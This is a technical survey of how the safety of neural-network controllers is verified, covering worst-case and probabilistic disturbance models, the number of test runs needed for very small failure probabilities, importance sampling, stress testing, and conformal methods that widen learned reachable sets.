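A stochastic game contains chance events and players who make choices. The analyst can treat the disturbance as an opponent who sees the current state and picks the worst value, while chance determines the rest. The result is less pessimistic than the one from sampling gusts and bounding everything else, because this opponent cannot see future random events.

*Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) surveys tools for such games. It describes a version of VerticalCAS in which both aircraft carry the neural system. Each pilot chooses among a few accelerations, and each pilot's trust in the system changes at random.

 

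If the analysis treats the second pilot as an adversary, its results hold whatever that pilot does. However, it misses the outcomes in which both pilots cooperate and so reach a safe separation sooner.

Games take a lot of computation to solve. The established tools only handle games with finitely many states, and for games with neural networks and continuous states, *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* describes only prototypes. No algorithm can decide reachability over an unlimited horizon for all such games, even without chance events.

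### How harsh the worst case is

Critics of worst-case analysis have two good arguments. First, Katz and colleagues point out that a reachability tool classifies a system as unsafe if any permitted pattern of accelerations leads to a collision, however improbable. Second, the bounds may be guesses, and a sound proof for winds up to 1 does not cover a wind of 1.1. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) argues that known bounds on disturbances are uncommon in practice and make controllers overly cautious. Position estimates from standard filters, for example, can have errors with no firm upper limit.

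However, a distribution requires many more assumptions than a bound. For the drifting vehicle, the bound is a single number, whereas the distribution must describe how 50 successive wind values depend on one another. The Zeppelin and VerticalCAS cases show that an analysis can miss failures when a convenient distribution makes the disturbances that cause them rare.

The disagreement matters most when disturbances accumulate. In the wind example, the worst case is 12 standard deviations from the mean. If a controller halved the vehicle's deviation at every step, so that x(k+1) = 0.5 x(k) + 0.1 w(k), the worst case would be 0.2, which is three standard deviations from the mean. Designing for the worst case would then require little extra margin, and the engineer would not need to justify a probability distribution.

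When worst-case analysis is impractical, recordings of real wind are better evidence than independent random draws. Replaying each 50-step recording whole, as one sample, preserves any persistence in the wind. This does not help with an attacker or a pilot whose habits may change, because their future choices may not follow the same distribution as their past ones.

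## The number of tests needed for very small failure probabilities

An engineer with a fixed safety limit may need only the probability of violating it, not a reachable set. For example, a quadrotor flight might count as a failure whenever it violates its altitude specification. The binomial calculation behind the coverage proofs also bounds this failure probability. However, aircraft and cars must meet failure probabilities far below the 5% or 1% typical of reachability papers, and the number of tests needed grows in inverse proportion as the required probability shrinks.

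### Runs without a failure

By the holdout bound, N failure-free runs rule out a failure probability of ε or more with confidence 1 − δ if (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ. For small ε, the left-hand side is close to e^(−εN), so the number of runs must be about

N = ln(1/δ) / ε

At 95% confidence, the numerator ln(1/δ) is ln 20, or about 3. If the engineer allows one failure in the N tests, the condition becomes e^(−εN)(1 + εN) ≤ δ, and the numerator rises to 4.74.

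| ε to rule out | Runs, no failures | Runs, one failure | Runs, ten failures | Time for the failure-free runs at 0.01 s each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,700 | 17,000 | 30 seconds |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.7 million | 17 million | 8.3 hours |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 17 billion | 347 days |

The engineer has to choose the column before testing. Someone who plans 3,000 runs, sees one failure and then continues to 4,700 has two chances to pass. A controller with a true failure probability of 10⁻³ would pass this procedure 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

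After a failure, engineers usually want to repair the controller rather than test it further. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad repair can make a program less reliable by any amount, so earlier successes are weak evidence that the new version is reliable. Retraining a neural network typically changes parameters throughout the network, which makes it hard to argue that the earlier test results still apply.

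### Simulated runs and real ones

The times in the table are for one processor core. On 10,000 cores, 3 billion runs take 50 minutes. If the limit of 10⁻⁹ applies per flight hour rather than per five-second flight, the number of runs is 720 times higher, and the simulation takes 25 days on the same cores. A real quadrotor would need 475 years in the air to complete 3 billion five-second flights. It could complete 30,000 flights, enough for ε = 10⁻⁴, in 42 hours.

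At this scale, even the random number generator can undermine the independence of the runs. A 32-bit seed has only 4.3 billion possible values, so if each of 3 billion runs starts from a random seed, many seeds repeat and only about 2.2 billion of the runs are different.

A larger problem is that the simulator may not fail when the real aircraft would. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their earlier paper and noted that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts about the test harness and the test oracle, the program that decides whether a run has failed, then matter more than the number of runs. They recommend expressing these doubts as probabilities. For example, an engineer may be 99% sure that the simulator reproduces every important failure, but think that the real failure probability could be 10⁻⁴ if it doesn't.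 The overall failure probability could then be about 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶, even if billions of simulated runs succeed.

### The ultra-high reliability arguments

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone could not establish the reliability that aircraft software needs. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. One unit under test would take 1.14 million years on average to fail. With 10,000 units tested at the same time, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

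Butler and Finelli also considered testing faster than real time. Their expected test time is

D = R·K·t / P

where K is the number of inputs the system processes per second, R the time in seconds to test one input, t the mission length and P the permitted failure probability. They saw little hope in this for flight control. Such systems process at least 10 inputs per second, and checking each answer often takes longer than computing it, so R·K would be around 1 or higher.

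That part of the argument no longer holds for small neural control loops with fast simulators. The quadrotor's network receives 10 inputs per second, and a simulation that handles 50 inputs in 0.01 seconds gives R·K = 0.002. The expected time falls to 2,300 years on one core, or 83 days on 10,000 cores.

Butler and Finelli's objections to shortcuts remain sound. One shortcut is to extrapolate the improvement from removing bugs. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the last bug alone would take 340,000 years of testing in real time.

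Another shortcut is redundancy. Suppose three independently written programs vote once per second, and each gives a wrong answer with probability 10⁻⁶ on each vote. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong on the same vote is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. If their errors coincide, this probability could be as high as 10⁻² per hour. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than independence would predict. Neural networks trained on the same data are likely to share errors as well, so an engineer should not multiply their failure probabilities without evidence that their errors are independent.

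Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian inference, which updates a prior belief about the failure rate after each observation. For an observer who starts with a particular form of ignorance about the failure rate, the probability that a program survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. It must run for 10⁹ hours without failure to have an even chance of running for another 10⁹.

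An observer with a strong prior belief can claim more, but most of the confidence then comes from that belief. If the required median time to failure is a million hours and the test lasts 1,000 hours, the observer must essentially believe in the million hours before the test begins. A good record with earlier projects is not enough to justify that belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n projects, the expected probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten projects.

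In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much evidence its developers can collect. They rejected the reading of others who have cited the paper as setting a fixed limit, often a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵.

### Miles of road testing

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the failure-free formula to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. One hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to 435 million miles.

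Other goals need far more driving:

| Goal at 95% confidence | Miles, for deaths | Miles, for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No failures, rate at most the human rate | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Show a 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million |

Power is the probability that the test detects the improvement if it is real. The number of miles required depends strongly on the size of that improvement, and detecting a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot establish safety by test-driving alone before they release the cars.

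In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) objects to the assumed fleet of 100 cars. With 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, the 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years instead of 400. His arithmetic is right, but Kalra and Paddock were asking what developers can show before that many cars are on public roads.

Since then, Waymo has driven almost the distance in their first calculation, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than its benchmark for human drivers on similar streets, a 95% reduction. This implies about three crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. With three crashes, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 2.9 per 100 million miles, far below the benchmark of 21. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*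 (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

The difference is large enough to show up in a few hundred million miles. The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of 95% confidence. These calculations also assume that the cars and their surroundings stay the same. In the same discussion, Lorenzo Strigini agrees that they usually don't, but still finds the calculation useful because it reveals claims that would be too optimistic even under ideal conditions.

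### Conservative Bayesian inference

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu et al., 2019) points out that earlier mileage calculations leave out what the developers learned before testing, and proposes conservative Bayesian inference as a remedy. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution over failure probabilities, and an engineer who can justify only part of it may fill in the rest too optimistically. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the justified part and assumes the worst case for the rest.

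For example, an engineer may be 90% sure that a controller's failure probability is negligible, and have no view about the remaining 10%. The method considers every prior distribution consistent with this belief, updates each one on k failure-free runs, and reports the lowest probability that the next m runs all succeed. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) proves which prior gives this lowest probability. In this example, it puts the whole 10% on a single failure probability, small enough that the controller had a good chance of passing the tests but large enough to create a substantial risk of failure in the next m runs. For m = k, this failure probability is about 0.72/k.

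The effect on the claims is large. After a million failure-free runs, their formula gives the following results for the next million:

| Prior confidence that failures are negligible | Guaranteed probability that the next million runs succeed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 97% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 10% | 48% |

To raise the guaranteed probability to 99%, the engineer with 90% prior confidence needs about 3.4 million failure-free runs, while Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer needs 99 million.

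The 90% still needs justification. Strigini acknowledges in the 2025 discussion that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues expect some reliability targets to remain too high to verify (*Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*, 2020). A sound proof on an accurate model would be a strong reason for prior confidence in a neural controller, but low average error during training would not. The runs also have to be independent. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that even small correlations between test outcomes can significantly change the conservative results.

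### A limit on saving runs

If each run reveals only success or failure, choosing test cases carefully is only a little more efficient than running billions of random ones. Suppose we divide all possible runs into 1,000 groups, each with probability 1/1,000 in operation, and the controller fails in exactly one unknown group. Testing some groups more often means testing others less. Even testing each group in turn takes 950 runs for a 95% chance of reaching the failing group, compared with 3,000 random runs.

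Reducing the number of tests further requires extra information, such as the distance to an obstacle, and an assumption about how that information relates to failures. Any certificate from such a method is only as reliable as that assumption.

### Sequential statistical model checking

Statistical model checking tests a precisely stated property on simulated runs. A monitoring program labels each run a success or a failure, and a statistical test determines when there is enough evidence. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, does this without fixing the number of runs in advance.

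The engineer chooses a failure probability that would be unacceptable, such as 10⁻³, and one that would be clearly acceptable, such as 10⁻⁴. The test then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a running number Λ = 1.
2. After each success, multiply Λ by 0.9999/0.999. After each failure, multiply it by 0.1.
3. Accept the controller if Λ reaches 20, and reject it if Λ falls to 1/20.

The factors compare how likely each outcome is under the two probabilities. The test has at most a 5% chance of accepting a controller whose failure probability is 10⁻³ or more, and at most a 5% chance of rejecting one whose failure probability is 10⁻⁴ or less. For failure probabilities between these values, the test gives no guarantee about its decision.

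A controller without failures passes after 3,327 runs, slightly more than in the fixed test, because the sequential test can continue after a failure. Each failure adds about 2,560 runs to the number needed to pass. For a controller with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, the test takes about 4,300 runs on average, whereas a fixed test with the same two error limits needs about 6,300. A poor controller that fails once in 100 runs is usually rejected at its second failure, after about 200 runs.

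The result is a finite-sample certificate that requires no assumption about where failures occur. The reduction in runs is greatest for bad controllers, but accepting a good one still takes a number of runs proportional to 1/ε.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation and then corrects for the change:

1. Choose a distribution Q under which failures are more frequent than under the operational distribution P.
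2. Simulate N runs with disturbances from Q.
3. Give each failed run a weight equal to its probability under P divided by its probability under Q.
4. Add up the weights and divide by N.

The drifting vehicle from the discussion of bounded disturbances shows how much this can reduce the number of runs. At each of 50 steps, the wind moves the vehicle 0.1 to the left or right with equal probability. The vehicle fails if it ends more than 4.5 to the right, which requires at least 48 steps to the right. Of the 2⁵⁰ possible wind sequences, 1,276 lead to failure, so the failure probability is 1.1 × 10⁻¹². Ordinary simulation would need about 88 trillion runs to estimate this probability with a relative standard error of 10%. If Q makes the wind blow to the right with probability 0.96, two-thirds of the runs fail, and about 230 runs give the same precision.

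Suppose there is also a wall on the left, so that ending more than 4.5 to the left is a failure too. The true failure probability doubles. Under Q, the chance that a run reaches the left wall is below 10⁻⁶⁰, so the engineer will get the same estimate as before, with the same small standard error. The estimator is still unbiased because a run that reached the left wall would have an enormous weight, but the engineer will never see such a run.

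A common safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the runs from P. If that share is one half, the engineer needs twice the original number of failure-free runs to rule out an unknown failure mode with the same confidence. The safeguard therefore restores the certificate, but the engineer no longer saves any runs.

An engineer who can prove where failures occur can use fewer runs and still keep the finite-sample certificate. Suppose the wind is uniform between −1 and 1 and changes only every ten steps. The final position is then the sum of five wind values, and it can exceed 4.5 only if all five are above 0.5. The probability that all five are above 0.5 is 1/1,024. By simulating only such winds, the engineer can bound the probability of a right-hand failure with 1/1,024 as many runs.

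### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting divides a rare failure into a series of less rare events. It needs a score that rises as a run approaches failure, such as the vehicle's greatest distance to the right:

1. Simulate 1,000 runs and set the first level at a score that one-tenth of them reach.
2. Discard the other runs. Copy the remaining ones from the moment they reached the level, until there are 1,000 again.
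3. Continue each copy with new random disturbances, and set the next level in the same way.
4. Stop when the next level would be at or beyond failure, and multiply the fractions of runs that reached each level, including failure itself.

With six levels that each contribute a factor of one-tenth, the estimate is 10⁻⁶ after 6,000 runs, many of which start partway through. If the levels were independent, the relative standard error would be about 23%, and ordinary simulation would need 18.5 million runs to match it. In practice the copies share part of their history, so the error is larger.

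The quadrotor benchmark has no disturbances, so copies of a flight would all follow the same path. An engineer can instead change the starting states slightly at random and accept or reject each change by a rule that preserves the distribution P among flights above the current level.

Splitting normally yields an estimate rather than a certificate, and its accuracy depends on the score. Suppose one start in 10,000 leads to a region where half of the flights fail without first reaching a high score. There is a 90% chance that none of the first 1,000 flights reaches that region. If later levels then direct the search elsewhere, the engineer may report 10⁻⁶ when the true probability is above 5 × 10⁻⁵. Repeating the procedure with different random numbers measures sampling variation, but every repetition can miss the same region.

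### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system can fail. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for an aircraft collision avoidance system. The method treats the simulation as a game in which a learning algorithm chooses the disturbances:

1. At each step, the algorithm picks a disturbance and the simulator advances.
2. The algorithm receives a higher reward for more probable disturbances, measured by the logarithm of their probability.
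3. If the run ends without a failure, the algorithm receives a penalty that grows with the distance to the nearest failure.
4. Reinforcement learning or a tree search uses the rewards to choose better disturbances in the next run.

For the vehicle with left and right gusts, the distance penalty quickly steers the search toward a steady wind. But the search does not give the failure probability. Each complete wind sequence has probability 9 × 10⁻¹⁶, while a right-hand failure is 1,276 times as likely because 1,276 sequences cause one. With continuous disturbances, a single path has probability zero, and its probability density does not give even a lower bound on the failure probability.

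As with other searches for worst-case disturbances, failing to find a failure does not certify that the system is safe. Engineers can use the failures that the search finds as starting points for importance sampling, with a separate part of Q concentrated around each one. In the example with two walls, finding both failure modes would correct the missing factor of two. The estimate would still leave out any failure modes that the search missed.

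## Simulation studies of learned reachable sets with calibrated error margins

An engineer can compute a flowpipe once and compare it with any number of safety limits, whereas a failure probability applies to one limit and has to be estimated again if the limit changes. An engineer who has a simulator but not its equations can train a surrogate model on simulated trajectories, compute the surrogate's reachable sets with a sound tool, and enlarge them by a margin that covers the surrogate's errors.

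### Enlarging the flowpipe of a surrogate

The method that Hashemi and colleagues published in 2024 has five steps:

1. Draw starting states from the distribution P, simulate K steps from each, and set some of the trajectories aside for calibration.
2. Train a neural network F on the rest. Its input is the starting state x₀, and its outputs are predictions for all n state variables at all K steps.
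3. Compute a sound flowpipe X̄ of the network, which contains F(x₀) for every x₀ in the initial set X₀.
4. Score each calibration trajectory by its largest scaled prediction error, R = maxⱼ αⱼ|xⱼ − Fⱼ(x₀)|, where j runs over the nK predicted values. Take the conformal threshold q of these scores.
5. Enlarge the flowpipe to X = X̄ ⊕ E, where E is a zonotope, in this case a box with half-width q/αⱼ in component j.

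The set X̄ ⊕ E contains a new trajectory x with probability at least 1 − ε. With at least that probability, the trajectory's score is at most q, so its error x − F(x₀) lies in E. The prediction F(x₀) lies in X̄ because the sound computation covers every permitted starting state. The trajectory is the sum of its prediction and its error, so it lies in X̄ ⊕ E.

The proof works for any surrogate. An inaccurate one has large calibration errors, which make the flowpipe loose but still valid. The sound computation is also easier than for the original loop. F is an ordinary network that maps x₀ to the whole trajectory in one pass, so the tool needs no plant equations and does not have to handle feedback.

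Hashemi and colleagues use networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Their tool, NNV, represents sets as star sets, a generalization of zonotopes. Its exact method splits a set whenever a unit's input could be either positive or negative, which can produce very many pieces. Its approximate method encloses the result in a single larger set. Dividing X₀ into smaller boxes first makes the approximate method tighter.

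### Training a surrogate that needs a small margin

In their 2023 paper, Hashemi and colleagues trained networks to predict one step and applied them repeatedly, which compounds the errors. If each step can stretch distances by 10% and the network adds an error of 1 millimeter per step, the total error after 50 steps can reach 1.16 meters. A network that predicts all steps directly from x₀ avoids this because it never uses its own predictions as input.

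The disadvantage is the network's size. For 12 variables and 100 steps, it has 1,200 outputs and, with hidden layers of 200 and 400 units, about 564,000 parameters. Hashemi and colleagues found it impractical to train such a network in full, so they trained it on every second step and interpolated the rest. This works well only if the trajectories are smooth.

They also changed the training loss. Training usually minimizes the mean squared error, but the margin depends on a high quantile of the errors. Suppose one surrogate is off by 1 centimeter on every flight, while another is off by 0.1 centimeters on 94% of flights and by 4 centimeters on the rest. The second has a slightly lower mean squared error but needs a margin four times as large for 95% coverage.

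The training therefore includes an estimate q of the desired quantile and minimizes

Σᵢ [ (1 − ε) max(Rᵢ − q, 0) + ε max(q − Rᵢ, 0) ]

For ε = 0.05, a score above q is penalized 19 times as much per unit of distance as a score below it. The total penalty is smallest when q is the 95% quantile, with about 5% of the scores above it. A second term, q Σⱼ 1/αⱼ, is the sum of the box's half-widths. Minimizing both terms together trains the network to reduce the errors that determine the margin. On a periodic system with two state variables, this gave a visibly tighter flowpipe than training on the mean squared error. The comparison also changed how the weights αⱼ were chosen, so the loss function may not account for all of the improvement.

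Training also penalizes the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. A network can fit every training trajectory and still vary sharply between them, and the sound tool has to include those variations in X̄. If an initial state can be 0.2 from the center of the box, a constant of 50 allows the prediction to differ by 10 from the prediction at the center, while a constant of 2 allows only 0.4. However, too strong a penalty would prevent the surrogate from fitting a system that does stretch distances.

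### Many small surrogates and a rotated error box

*PCA-DDReach* (Hashemi et al., 2025) uses a small network for each segment of the trajectory, which is a single time step in the quadcopter and powertrain experiments. Each network takes x₀ as input, so errors still do not compound, and several networks can train at the same time. Each quadcopter network has 24 hidden units and 612 parameters. Together, 100 of them have about a ninth as many parameters as the single large network, and each is small enough for NNV's exact method.

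The second change concerns the error box. Suppose the scaled errors in altitude and vertical speed both range from −1 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.1. An upright box around them has an area of 4. A box turned by 45 degrees can follow the narrow band in which the errors lie, and its area is only 0.4. Principal component analysis finds such directions from the training errors. If m is the mean error and the columns of V are the directions, the new coordinates of an error e are

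r = Vᵀ(e − m)

The method then scores each calibration trajectory by its largest scaled coordinate, and the earlier proof applies unchanged. With one segment per time step, the analysis detects correlations between variables at the same step but not between steps.

For the 4,501-step quadcopter flight, the method trains a network only for every tenth step. For the steps in between, it uses weighted averages of the neighboring networks' outputs. Training a network for every step would have required ten times as many training runs, and a single network for the whole trajectory would have had 54,012 outputs.

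### Results for trajectory predictors

The three papers by Hashemi and colleagues cover systems with 2 to 27 state variables:

| Study | System | States | Steps | Target coverage | Calibration trajectories | Time for surrogate flowpipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashemi and colleagues, 2023 | Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 99% | 40,000 | 10 s |
| | Quadcopter | 12 | 50 | 99% | 40,000 | 7 s |
| | Laub-Loomis model | 7 | 200 | 99% | 160,000 | 93 s |
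| Hashemi and colleagues, 2024 | Periodic system | 2 | 50 | 95% | 10,000 | 23 s |
| | Quadcopter | 12 | 100 | 99.99% | 20,000 | 160 s |
| | Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 50 | 99.99% | 30,000 | 1.6 s |
| Hashemi and colleagues, 2025 | Quadcopter | 12 | 100 | 99.99% | 20,000 | 143 s |
| | Quadcopter | 12 | 4,501 | 99.99% | 20,000 | 135 s |
| | Powertrain | 27 | 4,000 | 95% | 10,000 | 256 s |

The 2025 times are the average time per network multiplied by the number of networks. The Laub-Loomis and Van der Pol systems are standard test problems without a neural controller. Training took much longer than computing the flowpipe. In the first two papers, each surrogate took between 25 minutes and two and a half hours to train. In the third, the small networks took an average of 34 to 41 seconds each, with 18 processors working in parallel.

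The 2024 study measured coverage on fresh simulations. For the periodic system, 95.05% of 300,000 trajectories had scores within the threshold, almost exactly the target, while 96.3% of 10,000 trajectories stayed inside the flowpipe. The flowpipe covers more because it adds the error box to the predictions for every possible starting state, so a trajectory that strays too far from its own prediction can still be close enough to the prediction for another starting state.

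In the quadcopter experiment, which used 20,000 calibration trajectories and a 99.99% coverage target, the threshold is the second-highest score. The guarantee is only marginal, meaning that it holds on average over calibration sets, and about 41% of those sets would give a threshold with less than 99.99% coverage. With 95% confidence, Hashemi and colleagues could claim only 99.976% coverage for the threshold they obtained. Claiming 99.99% with the same confidence would have required at least 29,956 calibration trajectories.

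The tests support the result fairly well. About 99.99% of 300,000 new trajectories had scores within the threshold, and none of 10,000 left the flowpipe. The second test establishes only that coverage is at least about 99.97%, with 95% confidence.

The evidence on set size is mostly visual. In plots of individual state variables, the 2025 flowpipe for the 100-step quadcopter problem is tighter than the 2024 one. But the newer method also changed the networks and the sound computation, so the plots do not show how much the rotated error box contributed.

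Except in experiments that deliberately shifted the distribution, the test trajectories came from the same simulator as the calibration data. These tests confirm that the method achieves its coverage on the simulated distribution. The studies count the trajectories that leave the learned reachable set but do not measure how far outside it they go. For the quadcopter, that distance has no upper limit because the simulated noise is Gaussian.

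### Making propagation linear

A different surrogate makes long horizons easier for the sound tool. Some nonlinear systems become linear when described by more variables. For example, take

x₁ → 0.9x₁,  x₂ → 0.5x₂ + x₁²

The square makes this system nonlinear. If we add a third variable z₃ = x₁², then x₂ → 0.5x₂ + z₃ and z₃ → 0.81z₃, so all three variables follow linear rules. A Koopman operator generalizes this idea by giving a linear rule for how functions of the state evolve. Most systems need infinitely many extra variables, so practical methods approximate the operator with finitely many.

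Nath, Yin and Chou (2026), in *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators*, learn this approximation from data. An encoder network maps the state x to a longer vector z, matrices A and B advance it by z → Az + Bu, where u is the control input, and a decoder network maps z back to a state. The encoder is part of the real control loop as well as the surrogate, because the controller encodes each measured state and applies linear feedback to keep the system near a planned reference trajectory.

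An analysis of a nonlinear plant and controller over T steps has to bound 2T nonlinear functions. For the Koopman surrogate, the tool bounds the encoder once and the decoder once for any given time step, and everything between them is linear. Nath and colleagues then compare the decoded predictions with trajectories of the true simulated system and enlarge the sets as Hashemi and colleagues do, with one score per trajectory. Their results are:

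| System | States | Steps | Target coverage | Measured coverage | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 3 | 100 | 99% | 100% | 0.3 s |
| Planar quadcopter | 6 | 100 | 99% | 100% | 0.4 s |
| Quadcopter | 12 | 200 | 99% | 100% | 0.7 s |
| Hopping robot | 11 | 225 | 99% | 100% | 11 s |
| Swimming robot | 28 | 400 | 95% | 99.5% | 21 s |

Each experiment used 100 calibration trajectories. The times include calibration and computing the reachable sets, but not training the surrogate. For the two robots, calibration takes nearly all the time, and computing the reachable sets takes about half a second.

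On the 12-state quadcopter, Nath and colleagues also ran the 2024 method of Hashemi and colleagues. Its sets had an average log-volume of −23.4, compared with −40.7 for the Koopman method. If these are natural logarithms, its sets had about 30 million times the volume, which makes them about four times as wide in each of the 12 dimensions. A sound method applied directly to the quadcopter took 36 minutes and also gave wider sets than the Koopman method, but its guarantee was deterministic.

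The choice of functions for the longer list strongly affects prediction accuracy. When Nath and colleagues used degree-three polynomials for the hopping robot, the predictions diverged by the eighth step. Over the first five steps, the typical height error was about 2,700, compared with 0.01 for the learned encoder.

Although the measured coverage is 100%, 100 calibration trajectories are too few for a firm 99% guarantee. The threshold is the highest of the 100 scores, and for 37% of calibration sets this threshold has less than 99% coverage. With 95% confidence, the proof guarantees only 97% coverage. The observed coverage is higher because the enlarged sets contain more than the proof requires, as in the periodic example.

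Nath and colleagues compare this with a purely conformal region, which uses no reachable sets. With 1,000 samples, its coverage fell up to five percentage points short of its target. They attribute the shortfall partly to the state dimension and horizon, but neither affects the sample size needed for a single score. For a 99% target and 1,000 exchangeable trajectories, coverage should vary by only about 0.3 percentage points, so a five-point shortfall probably has another cause, such as a small number of test runs.

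The method can also calibrate one margin in advance for many reference trajectories. The robot needs no new calibration when its task changes, but the sets grow. The same conversion from log-volume gives sets about twice as wide per direction for the 12-state quadcopter and 15 times as wide for the planar one. The guarantee also holds only on average over references. With 99% coverage, the robot could leave its set every time on one reference in a hundred, and a robot that repeats the same task might be repeating that reference.

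### Calibrating the finished set

Both methods have extra coverage because they calibrate the surrogate's error before adding it to a set. An analyst can instead calibrate the set itself. *Transformer-Enhanced Data-Driven Output Reachability with Conformal Coverage Guarantees* (2026) trains a Transformer to predict the zonotopes that a slower sound algorithm would compute. The calibration score is the smallest uniform enlargement of the predicted zonotope that would make it contain the observed output, or zero if the output is already inside.

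The Transformer's zonotopes have no coverage guarantee without calibration. Relying on calibration removes the need for a sound analysis of the surrogate and avoids adding a margin where the set is already large enough. The method can calibrate each time step separately or use one score for whole trajectories.

The simplest version uses no surrogate. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) describes a "naive" method that calibrates a single box around sampled network outputs, and considers it for image-segmentation networks. The box is valid in any number of dimensions, but it does not account for how the outputs depend on the input, so it is loose when the set of outputs is curved or tilted. Huang and colleagues use a surrogate between these extremes, a least-squares linear model whose sets are easy to propagate as zonotopes.

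### Learning a safety value function

Engineers can also work backward from an unsafe set to find the initial states from which the system can avoid it. Let l(x) be the signed distance from state x to the unsafe set, negative inside the set. The value function V(x, t) is the smallest signed distance reached between time t and the horizon T, starting from x at time t, when the controller acts to maximize that distance and the disturbance acts to minimize it. An initial state x is unsafe if V(x, 0) ≤ 0, and the set of all such states is called the backward reachable tube.

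The value function satisfies a Hamilton–Jacobi equation:

min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l(x) − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x)

H = maxᵤ min_d ∇V · f(x, u, d)

Here f gives the system's velocity in state space, u is the control input and d is the disturbance. H is the rate at which V changes as the state moves when the control and disturbance are both chosen optimally. The equation keeps V constant along an optimal trajectory until its closest approach. The term l(x) − V prevents V from exceeding the current distance, since the smallest distance from now on cannot be greater than the distance now.

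Classical solvers compute V on a grid of states. They are practical only up to about five variables, since with 100 points per variable, a nine-variable problem needs 10¹⁸ points. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) represents V with a neural network. The network is first trained to match l(x) at the final time T. It is then penalized for violating the equation at randomly sampled states and times. The sampled times start near T and gradually extend earlier, so that correct values can spread backward. The method requires the system's equations but no solved examples.

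The trained network for V defines a controller, which applies the input u that increases V fastest. Bansal and Tomlin use sine activation functions in the network because both this controller and the equation depend on the gradient of V. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant on each piece and jumps between pieces.

DeepReach does not guarantee that the learned V is correct. Training reduces the equation's error at sampled points, but the network may still label some unsafe starting states as safe. When Nath and colleagues used a DeepReach value function to steer a unicycle around an obstacle to a goal, only 70% of 250 runs met the specification. The value function was uncorrected and had been trained by the developers of a competing method.

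### Correcting the value function by simulation

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, correct the learned safe set by raising the value that a start must exceed to count as safe:

1. Draw N starts at random from those that currently count as safe, and simulate each with the learned controller.
2. If any run is unsafe, raise the required value to the highest learned value among the unsafe starts.
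3. Repeat with fresh starts until a whole batch is safe.

The final batch contains no misses, so it serves as a holdout test that bounds the unsafe share of the safe set. Lin and Bansal tested this on a simulated car that had to avoid a circle with a radius of 0.25 meters. They deliberately stopped training the network after 8,000 of the usual 100,000 rounds. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻¹⁶, their formula required 75,683 starting states per batch, about twice as many as the exact holdout bound requires. The procedure finished in four iterations and raised the required value from zero to 0.37 meters.

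Each iteration is another chance to pass, but at δ = 10⁻¹⁶ this makes no practical difference.

More seriously, one badly misjudged start can force the procedure to discard much of the safe set. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore allow some unsafe runs. If k of N starts fail, they accept any ε for which the binomial sum B(k; N, ε) is at most δ. They derive this formula from both scenario optimization and conformal prediction. The conformal derivation contains the error that Dietrich and colleagues identified, but the holdout method gives the same formula for a set fixed before the test. Even if an analyst tries a million required values and picks the best, the total risk at δ = 10⁻¹⁶ is only 10⁻¹⁰.

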